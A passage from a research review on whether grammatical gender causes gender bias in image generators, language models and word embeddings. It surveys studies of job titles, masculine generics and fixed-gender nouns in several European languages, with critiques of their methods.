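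GPT-4's rewriting may also have removed the grammatical gender from the prompts. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), a study of image models in English and German, reports that the rewriting turned German prompts into English ones. If that happened here, the image model never received *einer einzelnen Wache*, and the feminine article could influence the image only through GPT-4's choice of English words, such as "her" or "woman".

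Researchers could have checked this by saving the rewritten prompts. According to Microsoft's documentation, *Prompt transformation*, its DALL-E 3 service returned the rewritten prompt with each image, and users couldn't turn the rewriting off. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiment there.

### Job titles in nine languages

A larger experiment used ordinary job titles instead of gender-divergent nouns. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAGBIG, a set of prompts covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The researchers left out Russian because the machine translations were too poor. Native speakers corrected the translations in the other languages. The researchers generated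 100 images for each of the 3,630 prompts with each of five multilingual models, then used a program called FairFace to classify over 1.8 million faces. FairFace's labels matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 250 generated images.

They measured bias by how far each prompt's results were from equal numbers of men and women:

MAD = (1/|X|) Σ |P(x) − 0.5|

Here X is the set of prompts, P(x) is the share of faces for prompt x that look like women (using men gives the same result), and MAD stands for mean absolute deviation. A prompt that gives 90 men and 10 women contributes 0.4. The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers and 0.5 if every prompt gives only men or only women.

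All five models scored well above chance in every language they had learned. The scores differed between languages, but Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link to grammatical gender. MultiFusion, for example, was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Prompts in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese produced strong bias without such titles.

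This doesn't contradict GRAMVIS, because MAD doesn't measure whether images lean towards men or women. If masculine job titles made a model draw more men in every job, nursing might move closer to equality while engineering moved further away, and the average distance from equality could stay the same. The researchers' main prompts used masculine titles for people in general (masculine generics). In the two models for which they report direction, most occupations leaned towards men in most languages.

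The experiment also shows that the models can follow grammatical gender when it specifies the person's gender. Feminine job titles, such as German *Buchhalterin* (female accountant), produced almost only images of women, even for jobs associated with men. But the suffix *-in* means that the person is female, whereas the feminine gender of *Wache* (guard) does not.

Indirect prompts with neutral wording, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" instead of "an accountant", lowered the average bias but left it well above the level of random choice. In MultiFusion the change was significant in German, French and Italian but not in English or Spanish, and in AltDiffusion it was significant in every language except Chinese.

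These prompts happen to test the effect of feminine grammar, because German *Person*, French *personne*, and Spanish and Italian *persona* are all feminine and take feminine articles. Like *sentinelle*, these nouns have a fixed gender, but they don't share its male stereotype. Most occupations still leaned towards men. Feminine agreement may have weakened the bias a little, but AltDiffusion also became less biased in English, Japanese and Korean, where "person" has no gender, so describing the work instead of naming the job must reduce bias by itself.

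Indirect prompts also produced pictures that matched the prompts slightly less well and more often showed somebody at work in a scene instead of a face. With MultiFusion, the median number of attempts needed to get 100 visible faces rose from 109 to 122.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the German gender star, a recent spelling that joins the masculine and feminine forms, as in *Jurist\*in* (lawyer). It reduced bias slightly overall, but mainly by replacing images of men with images of women, and MultiFusion then generated more women than men for most occupations. This is probably because the text encoder splits *Jurist\*in* into the two pieces of the feminine *Juristin* with the star between them, and the star seems to have little effect.

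Klassert and colleagues tested five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, with the English and German MAGBIG prompts and some of their own. With masculine German job titles, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more than 80% men, while the highest figure for any model with English titles was about 70%. Across all prompts combined, however, the German results looked less stereotyped in most groups of jobs. In construction and maintenance, for example, women made up 14% of the faces generated from English prompts and 30% of those from German prompts.

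However, about a quarter of the German prompts, by the paper's count, used feminine titles, which have no English counterpart and explicitly specify women. If the combined figures include these prompts and they produced only women, the other German construction prompts must have produced about 6% women, since 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 6% is roughly 30%. The same calculation gives a higher share of men for the remaining German prompts than for the English ones in all six groups of jobs. The apparent improvement in German may therefore come entirely from the feminine titles.

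### The default to men in newer models

The rival explanation for GRAMVIS works only if the models draw a man when they can't interpret the noun. Many image models do tend to draw men, but not all of them.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four English prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". GPT Image 1.5 drew 71% men, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 94% women. The share of men also depended heavily on the word. GPT Image 1.5 drew 99% men for "a human being" and only 28% for "someone". GRAMVIS used different models, but this result suggests that the word for "human" in its French prompts, *un humain*, might lead models to draw men even without its masculine article.

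Misinterpreted prompts don't always produce men either. When Friedrich and colleagues gave models prompts in languages they had not been trained on, the pictures often had little to do with the job, and the split between men and women was close to random. The rival explanation therefore works only if the model interprets enough of the prompt to draw a person at work, but not enough to draw the right kind of person. That is plausible for Flux or Ideogram with *bas-bleu*, but nobody has shown that it happened.

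OpenAI's newer models still show stereotypes about jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared GPT-image-1 with several versions of Stable Diffusion on five occupations. Men made up 69% of the people GPT-image-1 drew, against 85% for the older models. For programmers, the share was 80%, against 97% to 100% in the older models, but every construction worker GPT-image-1 drew was still a man. The comparison is rough at best because it used only 20 images per occupation and one prompt wording.

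*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four more recent image models, including GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on 1,831 prompts that left people's characteristics open. Another model scored the images for stereotypes from 0 to 5, and all four averaged above 3. GPT Image 2 had the highest average, 3.5, although its images matched the prompts 99.6% of the time. Following prompts more accurately evidently doesn't remove stereotypes where the prompt leaves a choice. The scores cover race and religion as well as jobs, so they don't measure the default to men separately.

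Models that interpret nouns more accurately might still produce different GRAMVIS results. They should draw a girl for *Backfisch*, and the article of *sentinelle* should influence their images less, since the noun can refer to anyone. If loss of meaning caused most of the 51-point effect, the effect should shrink in newer models, but it could persist if grammar caused it.

No published test of these newer models appears to have used gender-divergent nouns in the five languages. *SoS* (2026) comes closest in its choice of languages, with all five among its 14. It examines whether image models respond more to a prompt's surface form than to its meaning. But its prompts name cultural groups, and its translators had instructions to preserve any gender in the English, so it can't show what a model draws for *une sentinelle*.

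## Masculine nouns used for people in general

*Une sentinelle* is unusual because it has one form for both sexes. Most French nouns for people have two, and speakers choose between them according to the person's sex, so a female surgeon is *une chirurgienne* and a male one is *un chirurgien*. A listener can usually infer from the noun's gender whether the surgeon is a woman, whereas the gender of the word for a table gives no information about tables. *Chirurgienne* clearly makes people think of women, because "female" is part of its meaning. Nouns for people are therefore the clearest case in which grammar could bias a reader or a model.

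The masculine generic is a complication because it can refer to people of either sex. *Les chirurgiens* can be a group of men, a mixed group, or surgeons whose sex the speaker doesn't know. *INCLUSIFY* (2022), a project on inclusive German, describes this use of the masculine as the traditional rule in grammar textbooks. *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations* (Gygax, Sato and colleagues, 2021) points out that in French, a single man in a group of women is enough to require it. The feminine has no such use, so *les chirurgiennes* are all women.

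Fixed-gender person nouns also refer to people of any sex, but they have no partner of the other gender.

| | Masculine: men, or anyone | Feminine: women only | Fixed gender: anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | les étudiants (students) | les étudiantes | la personne (person) |
| Spanish | los profesores (teachers) | las profesoras | la víctima (victim) |
| Italian | i maestri (schoolteachers) | le maestre | la persona (person) |
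| German | die Ärzte (doctors) | die Ärztinnen | der Mensch (human being) |
| Russian | učitelja (teachers) | učitel'nicy | žertva (victim) |

The partner matters because it gives the writer a choice. Someone who writes *les étudiants* could have written *les étudiantes*, so a reader can infer that the students are probably not all women. Nobody has a choice with *la personne*, so a reader can't infer anything from its gender. (Russian job titles such as *vrač*, "doctor", are in between, with no established feminine partner but a choice of verb forms.)

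### How people read the masculine

*Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) tested whether readers apply the rule. University students read pairs of sentences in English, French or German and decided whether the second sensibly continued the first. The first sentence introduced a group, as in "The spies came out of the meeting room", and the second mentioned one or more of the women or men in it. Of the 36 group nouns, twelve had a male stereotype, twelve had a female one and twelve had neither. The French and German nouns were all masculine plurals, so under the rule any group could include women.

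The same team describes the results in *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009). English speakers followed the stereotypes and accepted women and men equally often after the neutral nouns. French and German speakers accepted men more often after all three kinds of noun. In an earlier survey, German speakers had estimated that only 11% of beauticians (*Kosmetiker*) were men, yet the bias towards men was as strong for the stereotypically female groups as for the others. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the French and German speakers also took longer to accept women, even as dressmakers.

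Speakers of different languages may differ in other ways, so comparing the same people in two languages is more convincing. In 2013, Sato and colleagues tested people who spoke both French and English. The participants followed gender stereotypes when they read in English and favoured male interpretations when they read in French, and this switch was larger in those who knew their second language better.

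*Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* (Sato, Gygax and Gabriel, 2016) replaced the second sentence with pictures. The 101 participants, who spoke French and German, saw a masculine plural noun and then two faces, either two men or a man and a woman, and judged whether the pair could represent the noun. The masculine form again favoured men, so the bias also occurs when people match words with pictures. Sato and colleagues also tested whether the German plural article *die*, which looks like the feminine singular, would make people think of women, but found no effect.

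### Naming famous people

In 2001, Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 German speakers to name celebrities, supposedly to test their knowledge of the media. People named more women when the request used a form that included women than when it used the masculine. The effect size was 0.59, but with so few participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.04.

*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in twelve laboratories, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Participants named three singers, three athletes, three politicians and three television hosts. The 1,479 people in the direct repetition named an average of 2.5 women out of twelve when the questions used the masculine (*Politiker*), 3.6 when they used the word pair (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) and 5.5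 when they used the spelling with a capital I (*PolitikerInnen*). The effect size was 0.84, larger than in the original.

An extended version had 2,697 participants. It added writers and actors, the gender star (*Politiker\*innen*), and a neutral wording that named the field, roughly "three persons in the domain of politics". The table rescales the published ratios so that the neutral wording scores 100.

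| Form in the request | Women named (neutral = 100) |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 84 |
| Neutral wording | 100 |
| Word pair | 119 |
| Gender star | 130 |
| Capital I | 169 |

Some people probably misread the capital-I form *PolitikerInnen* as the feminine *Politikerinnen*, which differs only in its lowercase i. When asked with the capital I, women named an average of 2.3 female singers out of three, although participants thought that men and women were about equally present among singers in the media. If some participants thought the request was for women only, the figure of 169 exaggerates the form's effect on readers who understand it. The misreading would also inflate the effect size of 0.84, which combines the capital I with the word pair. The effect size for the word pair alone was 0.51.

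### Whether the masculine is neutral by convention

Defenders of the masculine generic say that it is neutral by convention. French grammars describe it that way and children learn the rule at school, so *les musiciens* includes women just as English "dogs" includes bitches. In 2002 the Académie française, the official authority on French, went further and called it useless to write both the masculine and feminine forms of a role name.

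The defence is partly right, because people don't treat the masculine as meaning only men. German speakers found "Der Lehrer ist meine Schwester" (the teacher, masculine, is my sister) less wrong than "Die Lehrerin ist mein Bruder" (the teacher, feminine, is my brother). In a French experiment that Gygax and colleagues review, people decided whether a relative, such as a sister or a brother, could belong to a group such as *musiciens*. They said yes to 59% of the female relatives. If the masculine meant only men, they should have said yes to almost none. Still, 59% was well below the 95% for male relatives. The figure for female relatives fell to 48% when the list also contained feminine nouns such as *musiciennes*.

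In a later version, the experimenters reminded participants halfway through that the masculine can include women. Acceptance of female relatives rose from 58% to 95%, almost the same as for male ones. But participants still took longer to accept a female relative than a male one, and the reminder did not shorten this delay. Another experiment shortened it by including more pairs with women than with men. People evidently know the rule, but knowing it doesn't make the general meaning come to mind as easily as the male one, though practice may.

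The celebrity experiment tests the defence more directly, because a neutral masculine should produce as many women as neutral wording does. The masculine produced 16% fewer, so the defence fails. The effect size of 0.84 exaggerates the failure, though, because it compares the masculine with forms that mention women explicitly. Switching from the masculine to neutral wording raised the number of women by 19%, and switching from neutral wording to the word pair raised it by another 19%. So about half of the word pair's advantage comes from avoiding the masculine, and half from mentioning women.

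Much of the shortage of women among the singers named is not due to grammar. Even with neutral wording, men named on average 0.8 female singers out of three, and women named 1.2. Participants' political views and attitudes to inclusive language made little difference to the results.

The rule also gives readers a reason to think of men. A writer who knows that a group is all women would use the feminine, so the masculine makes an all-female group less likely. Suppose that 11% of beauticians are men and that a group has five members chosen at random. The chance that all five are women is 0.89⁵, or 56%. Leaving out all-female groups raises the expected share of men from 11% to 0.11 / 0.44, or 25%. A reader who reasoned perfectly would therefore think of more men after *Kosmetiker* than after a neutral word, but would still expect mostly women. This inference can't explain why German readers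 favoured men. It can't explain the celebrity results either, since nobody asking for three politicians has a particular group in mind.

The Académie also objected that double forms disrupt reading. Gygax and Gesto (2007) found that double forms slowed French readers at the first mention, but reading speed quickly returned to normal. In another French experiment, pupils aged fourteen and fifteen felt more capable of studying for a job when its description used both forms rather than the masculine alone. The effect held for boys as well as girls, which is hard to explain if the only problem with the masculine is that it leaves girls out.

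### Masculine generics in French model output

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) measured how often six language models use masculine generics when answering everyday questions in French. They built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people, removed prompts that referred to particular men, and used GPT-4o mini to check whether each noun in an answer referred to a person. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.

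The models answered 10,000 prompts that contained no masculine generics, such as a question about how some medicines cause weight gain. On average, 27.6% of the answers contained at least one masculine generic. The table compares the models' answers with two collections of human answers, one from French Wikipedia users and one from the Open Assistant project.

| | Answers with a masculine generic | The same, among answers that mention people | Masculine generics as a share of all nouns for people |
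|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 27–30% | 69–76% | 54–59% |
| Wikipedia users | 31% | 73% | 61% |
| Open Assistant | 23% | 74% | 65% |

The models use masculine generics about as often as people do. By the first measure they fall between the two human collections, and by the last they use slightly fewer than either. The comparison is rough because the people and the models mostly answered different questions. Only 677 of the 10,000 prompts came from the human collections. The counts may also include some nouns that aren't generic. For example, *homme* (man) is the ninth most common noun on the list of masculine generics, but it often refers only to a male person.

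With 4,556 prompts that did contain a masculine generic, the average rose to 78.6%. This rise overstates the effect of the user's wording, because a model can hardly explain how to become a lifeguard (*sauveteur*) without mentioning lifeguards. The increase is still clear among answers that mention people, from about 73% to about 95%, but some of it must come from repeating the user's noun.

Fewer than 1% of the models' answers to the first set of prompts contained an inclusive form, such as *il ou elle* (he or she) or *vendeur(euse)* (salesman or saleswoman), and the human answers had equally few. Llama used them most, at 0.9%, but sometimes incorrectly or for things that aren't people. Neutral nouns, mainly *personne*, appeared in 9% to 13% of the models' answers.

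Models can write more inclusively when instructed to. Doyen and Todirascu cite a German study by Schmidt and Hess (2026) in which a strict instruction to use neutral language substantially increased neutral and mixed forms. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) explores training models to write inclusive rather than neutral Polish, on the grounds that a fully neutral Polish would be largely unnatural.

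### Whether German inclusive forms work on a model

*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) turned a French reading experiment into a test for English and German models. In the German version, one sentence introduces a group, such as vets waiting on the steps, and the next says that some men, women or persons were in a good mood. The researchers wrote each of ten professions in eight ways, including the masculine, the feminine, word pairs and the gender star. They then measured the probability the model gave to *Männer* (men), *Frauen* (women) and *Personen* (persons) in the second sentence.

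Leo Mistral 7B, the only German model tested, always gave *Männer* (men) the highest probability, even after inclusive forms and the feminine *Tierärztinnen* (female vets). In English, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 usually matched the gender of the first sentence, but after neutral nouns it gave "men" three times the probability of "women".

Bartl and colleagues conclude that masculine bias in the German model overrides every neutral form. But their German sentences are a weaker test than their English ones. The English continuation is "some of the men", which has to refer back to the group. The German example has *einige Männer* ("some men"), who could be other people on the steps. No German reader would think that the female vets were men, so the model may simply have given *Männer* a high probability after *einige*, whoever the sentence was about. A better test would use *einige der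 Männer* ("some of the men").

All the inclusive forms made *Frauen* and *Personen* more probable than the masculine did, and of these the gender star raised *Frauen* most. The model also showed less masculine bias when it continued the sentence freely. Of 160 continuations, 100 referred back to the group. In these, masculine and feminine nouns mostly led to words of the same gender, and inclusive forms generally led to neutral words. Only one researcher classified these continuations, and the model often repeated the noun it had been given. Still, inclusive wording seems to change what this model writes, even if it doesn't make *Männer* and *Frauen* equally likely.

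### *Die Person* and *der Mensch*

Fixed-gender nouns allow a cleaner test of grammar, because German has two that mean almost the same thing. *Die Person* is feminine and *der Mensch* is masculine, but neither indicates a person's sex. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) uses both nouns in one of its five German datasets. Eight models each wrote about 2,000 descriptions of a fictional person, from six prompts that gave no other details. The person's sex matched the noun's gender in 53% to 80% of the descriptions, depending on the model.

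Combining these figures with each model's overall share of women gives the share of women for each noun, assuming that half of the descriptions came from prompts with each noun. If *f* is the share of women overall and *m* is the share of matches, the share of women is *f* + *m* − 0.5 for *Person* and *f* − *m* + 0.5 for *Mensch*.

| Model | Women overall | Matches | Women for *Person* | Women for *Mensch* |
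|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Uncensored | 38% | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 66% | 45% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |
| Euro | 70% | 57% | 77% | 63% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |

Every model wrote about women more often when given the feminine noun, and in three of them the difference was more than 50 percentage points. That is larger than most of the effects in the research on bridges and keys. In another dataset, 457 prompts described a person by a stereotype, such as working on a construction site. The person's sex matched the stereotype in 58% to 68% of the classified descriptions. In five of the eight models, the person's sex matched the noun's gender in the plain prompts more often than it matched the stereotype in these prompts.

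Pronouns may explain much of this, even if *Person* has no womanly connotation. In German, a writer can refer to *die Person* as *sie* (she) and to *der Mensch* as *er* (he) because the pronoun agrees with the noun. Gnadt and colleagues classified each description with a program that counted gendered words and with a language model, and used the result only when the two agreed. They may therefore have counted some descriptions as about women only because of *sie*. They checked 240 descriptions by hand and found the classification 95% accurate, but when *sie* is the only clue to gender, a human reader can't be sure the description is about a woman either.

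The pronoun could also affect the rest of the description. After writing *sie*, a model is more likely to use a woman's name, because singular *sie* usually refers to a woman. Counting only the descriptions that include a first name or a word such as *Frau* (woman) would show whether grammar had changed the person or just the pronoun. With only six prompts, other differences in wording might also affect the results.

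Masculine job titles caused a problem in a third dataset, made up of prompts for texts about people with various names and occupations. A model could interpret a masculine title as referring to a person of either sex, so Gnadt and colleagues had to specify that they meant a particular fictional person.

### Job titles in Spanish, Italian and Russian

Fixed-gender nouns can distort counts of women and men in Spanish, because feminine nouns such as *persona* and *víctima* can refer to men. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (2024) used GPT-4-turbo to count masculine and feminine nouns for people in collections of Spanish text. It counted 73.7% of the fixed-gender nouns as feminine, so excluding them would make the texts look even more masculine.

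The gender of a Spanish job title also affects programs that search for similar jobs. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025), searches for *abogado* and *abogada* (a male and a female lawyer) produced different rankings of the same list of masculine titles. In Spanish, all five models scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher with masculine queries, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the right titles near the top. The difference was smaller in French and below 0.01 in German. Masculine queries had the advantage of matching the grammatical gender of the listed titles, so the gap could arise without any stereotype about women lawyers.

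The Spanish and Italian evidence on nouns for people concerns stereotypes more than masculine generics. Sato and colleagues describe a Spanish experiment in which readers slowed down at *la carpintera* (the female carpenter) and *el enfermero* (the male nurse). In Italian, people who had just seen a noun such as *insegnante* (a male or female teacher) were slower to identify *lui* (he) or *lei* (she) when the pronoun went against the stereotype. Grammar evidently doesn't remove the influence of stereotypes, even if it outweighed them in the French and German experiments.

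Translation programs have to choose a gender when the English noun doesn't indicate one. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) examined older systems that translated occupations into Spanish, French, German and Russian. The systems wrongly made more occupations masculine than feminine. "Nurse" was an exception in German, where they tended to use *Krankenschwester*, the everyday word for a female nurse. "Guard" became *la guardia* in Spanish, a feminine noun that generally refers to the police, so its gender doesn't indicate the guard's sex.

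Russian errors are harder to judge, because a feminine title may exist without being in normal use. The translation study gives the example of *voditel'nica* (female driver), which Russians understand but barely use. *RuBia* (2024), a dataset for testing bias in Russian models, notes that many occupations have no established feminine form, while others have several. A female *doktor* can be a *doktorka* or a *ženščina-doktor* ("woman doctor"). Some feminine titles are common only in particular groups, such as feminists, and some people who worked on the dataset didn't know some of these words.

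RuBia nevertheless assumes that a feminine title should ideally be as probable as its masculine counterpart. A model that had learned ordinary Russian perfectly would fail this standard, since Russians often use the masculine title for a woman. The model could still show that the doctor is a woman by writing *vrač prišla* ("the doctor came", with a feminine verb), but a test that compares only the titles would miss this.

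## Stereotypes compared across languages

French and Russian mark a person's gender in nouns, adjectives and participles. English marks it mostly in pronouns, and Finnish doesn't mark it even in pronouns, because *hän* means both "he" and "she". If grammatical gender were a strong source of stereotypes, models should show more stereotyping in French and Russian than in English or Finnish. The stereotypes should also differ between languages that assign different genders to equivalent nouns.

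Languages differ in more than grammar. Jakiela and Ozier (2020), in *Gendered Language*, classified more than 4,000 languages and found that women have less schooling and are less often in paid work in countries where gendered languages are more common. Texts from those countries could be more prejudiced for reasons unrelated to grammar. The amount of training text also varies, and a model trained on little Maltese may show weak stereotypes in Maltese only because it processes the language poorly.

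Translation is another problem. Many tests compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one word, such as "He was timid" and "She was timid". In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a review of 106 papers, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) point out that both become the same sentence in Finnish, *Hän oli arka*. In French, translation can add a second difference. "Women talk a lot" can become *Les femmes sont bavardes*, and the version about men is *Les hommes sont bavards*, where the adjective also changes to agree with the noun.

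### One test in thirty languages

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages, including French, Spanish, Italian, German and Russian. It started from 3,565 English sentences that other researchers had written to express 16 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional or that men are leaders. All the sentences are in the first person. "I am emotional" doesn't show the speaker's sex in English, but a Slovak man says *Som emotívny* and a Slovak woman says *Som emotívna*.

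To find such pairs, Rowe and colleagues translated each sentence twice with Google Translate, once as the words of a man and once as the words of a woman. They kept both translations if they differed by at most two letters in a single word. For example, "I gave up easily without a fight" became *Mi sono arreso facilmente, senza combattere* and *Mi sono arresa facilmente, senza combattere* in Italian. If the translations were identical, they added "he said" and "she said", or "the man said" and "the woman said" in languages like Finnish. They discarded sentences whose translations differed by more than two letters or in more than one word.

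They then calculated how probable each version was to a model. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. If *m* is the average logarithm of these probabilities for the masculine version and *f* the average for the feminine one, the masculine share is

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − f))

which is 0.5 when the versions are equally likely. (The paper prints *m* and *f* the other way round, which would give the feminine share.) Suppose *m* is −2.3 and *f* is −2.1 for "I am emotional". The masculine share is then 0.45. If the averages are −2.0 and −2.2 for a sentence about leading a team, it is 0.55. The stereotype score is the average share for masculine stereotypes divided by the average for feminine ones, here 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. A score above 1 means the model follows the stereotypes. Dividing the two averages matters because models tend to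 prefer masculine forms whatever the sentence is about.

Every model leaned towards the stereotypes on average, and 13 of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across the languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The exceptions were the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. Models associated the sentences about sex more with women, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to texts sexualising women.

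The same stereotypes appeared in Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, which have no gender even in their pronouns, so models can learn them without grammatical gender. A noun's gender also doesn't seem to determine whether models associate a trait with men or women. The word for strength is feminine in all five of this report's main languages (*force*, *fuerza*, *forza*, *Stärke* and *sila*), yet models associate strength with men. This evidence is only suggestive, because a sentence can describe a strong person without using the noun.

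It is harder to say whether the stereotypes are stronger in gendered languages. Rowe and colleagues chart the scores for each language but don't compare the gendered languages with the genderless ones as groups. They do report that models generally scored higher in the languages they officially support, evidently because a better model of a language picks up more of its stereotypes.

The scores are also a poor basis for ranking languages, because averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a single gendered word. If the masculine version of a sentence is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the feminine one, the masculine share is 0.55 for a sentence of ten tokens and 0.52 for one of twenty. A model that splits Finnish words into more pieces than English ones would therefore look less stereotyped in Finnish. This might also explain part of the advantage of supported languages, since models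 usually split words in those languages into fewer pieces.

The wording also differs between languages. The French pairs end in "he said" and "she said", but the Spanish ones use "the man said" and "the woman said", because *dijo* alone can mean either. The Russian for "she said" is printed as *skazal ona*, with a masculine verb, instead of *skazala ona*. If the models received that form, the error made every feminine version less probable and probably lowered the Russian score slightly.

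In every model family that came in several sizes, larger models showed stronger stereotypes. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken the stereotypes, and sometimes strengthened them. Models learn agreement easily, so if it were the main source of the stereotypes, even quite small models should show them at nearly full strength. The increase with size fits better with the stereotypes coming from subtler patterns in what people write about women and men.

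### Whether the labels confuse grammar with sex

*EuroGEST* labels a sentence feminine because of its grammar and treats it as a woman's words. One could object that this equates grammatical gender with social gender, which would be a serious mistake for a noun like *sentinelle*.

The objection mostly fails because the adjectives and participles in these sentences agree with "I", so their gender depends on who is speaking. An Italian listener who hears *arresa* knows that a woman gave up. Fixed-gender nouns don't cause wrong labels either. *Sono una persona sensibile* ("I am a sensitive person") is the same for a man and a woman, so the procedure would count it as neutral despite the feminine *persona*. Professional translators checked 100 sentences in each language and agreed with 94.5% of the labels in the gendered languages.

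Some mistakes remain. In "I asked the artist on a date", the gendered ending can belong to the artist instead of the speaker, because Google Translate translates the sentence as if a man were asking out a woman. German shows a speaker's gender only in nouns, and some women use the masculine noun, as in *Ich bin Lehrer* ("I am a teacher"). *Persona* could also make "she said" more probable after a neutral sentence, much as *die Person* led German models to write about women.

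A larger limitation is that the test contains little grammatical gender. By the published counts, only about 37% of the sentences in the twenty gendered languages show the speaker's gender. For the rest, the test compares "he said" with "she said", as it does in English. *EuroGEST* is therefore good evidence that models stereotype people in many languages, but it provides little evidence on whether grammar causes the stereotypes.

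### Prejudice in 45 languages

DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra (2020), in *How language shapes prejudice against women*, directly compared languages with and without grammatical gender. They used static embeddings of 45 languages, trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. For each language, they measured whether words for men were closer than words for women to pleasant words such as "love" and "honest", and further from unpleasant ones such as "murder" and "ugly". Young (2020), in *Gender prejudice is more common in languages with grammatical genders*, reports that the Common Crawl embeddings significantly favoured men in 19 of 28 gendered languages and in none of 17 genderless ones. The difference was smaller for the Wikipedia embeddings, which significantly favoured men in 17 of 28 gendered languages and 4 of 16 genderless ones, with English among the four.

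The table shows how much the embeddings favoured men in seven of the languages. Each figure is the score for men's words minus the score for women's words, where a score is the words' average similarity to pleasant words minus their average similarity to unpleasant words.

| | Common Crawl | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| French | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| German | 0.019 | 0.008 |
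| Italian | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Spanish | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| English | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Finnish | 0.003 | −0.006 |

Russian and French stand out for their high scores in both collections. But on Wikipedia, English is level with German and Spanish and slightly above Italian, so having grammatical gender doesn't by itself predict a high score.

Grammatical agreement may explain some of the difference between the groups. The dictionary form of a French or Russian adjective is masculine, and masculine adjectives tend to occur near words for men. *Honnête* (honest) has the same form for both genders, so it doesn't cause this problem, but *heureux* (happy) would be closer to words for men than *heureuse* would. Five of the 25 pleasant words are adjectives, compared with two of the 25 unpleasant ones, so the score could associate men more strongly with pleasantness as a result.

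Another result strengthens the suspicion. In gendered languages, but not in genderless ones, words for men were closer than words for women to words for both competence and warmth, which is odd because people usually associate warmth with women. The two lists consist almost entirely of adjectives, so if the translators used dictionary forms, grammatical agreement would produce this result. DeFranza and colleagues suggest instead that masculine nouns keep reminding speakers of men, whom their culture already views more favourably.

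Most adjectives in German, Dutch, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have no separate masculine dictionary form, so comparing these languages with others is a rough test of the agreement explanation. In Common Crawl, the score for pleasant words averages 0.008 in these five languages and 0.026 in the nine Slavic ones, whose adjectives do have such a form. The explanation predicts this difference, but the two groups also differ in culture. Repeating the analysis with feminine adjectives would show whether the explanation is correct.

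Culture is hard to rule out as an explanation. DeFranza and colleagues found that the effect of grammatical gender remained when they adjusted for differences between countries, such as gender equality and economic development, and when they adjusted for language family. But 26 of the 28 gendered languages in the Common Crawl sample are Indo-European, and no other family in the sample has both gendered and genderless languages. Any comparison within a family therefore depends on three genderless languages: English, Armenian and Persian.

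Grammatical gender can hide a stereotype or create the appearance of one. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* reports how strongly embeddings associate men with careers and women with family, and men with science and women with the humanities, before and after a correction for grammatical gender. The figures are effect sizes, and positive values match the stereotype.

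| | Career and family: before | After | Science and humanities: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| German | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 1.31 | 1.52 | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| English | 1.66 | no correction | 0.88 | no correction |

English has the strongest stereotype in both tests, the opposite of what one would expect if grammatical gender were a major source of stereotypes. The correction raised every score in the gendered languages, probably because many nouns for sciences, such as Spanish *física* (physics), are feminine and so lean towards women. *Fuerza* (strength) leaned strongly towards women before the correction and towards neither sex after it.

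### Why Polish models look less biased

Biesialska, Solans and colleagues, in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, tested encoder models trained on English, German, Spanish or Polish. Their sentences had the form "She works in the construction sector", and they measured how much naming the sector changed the probability of the word for the person:

association = log (probability with the sector named / probability with the sector hidden)

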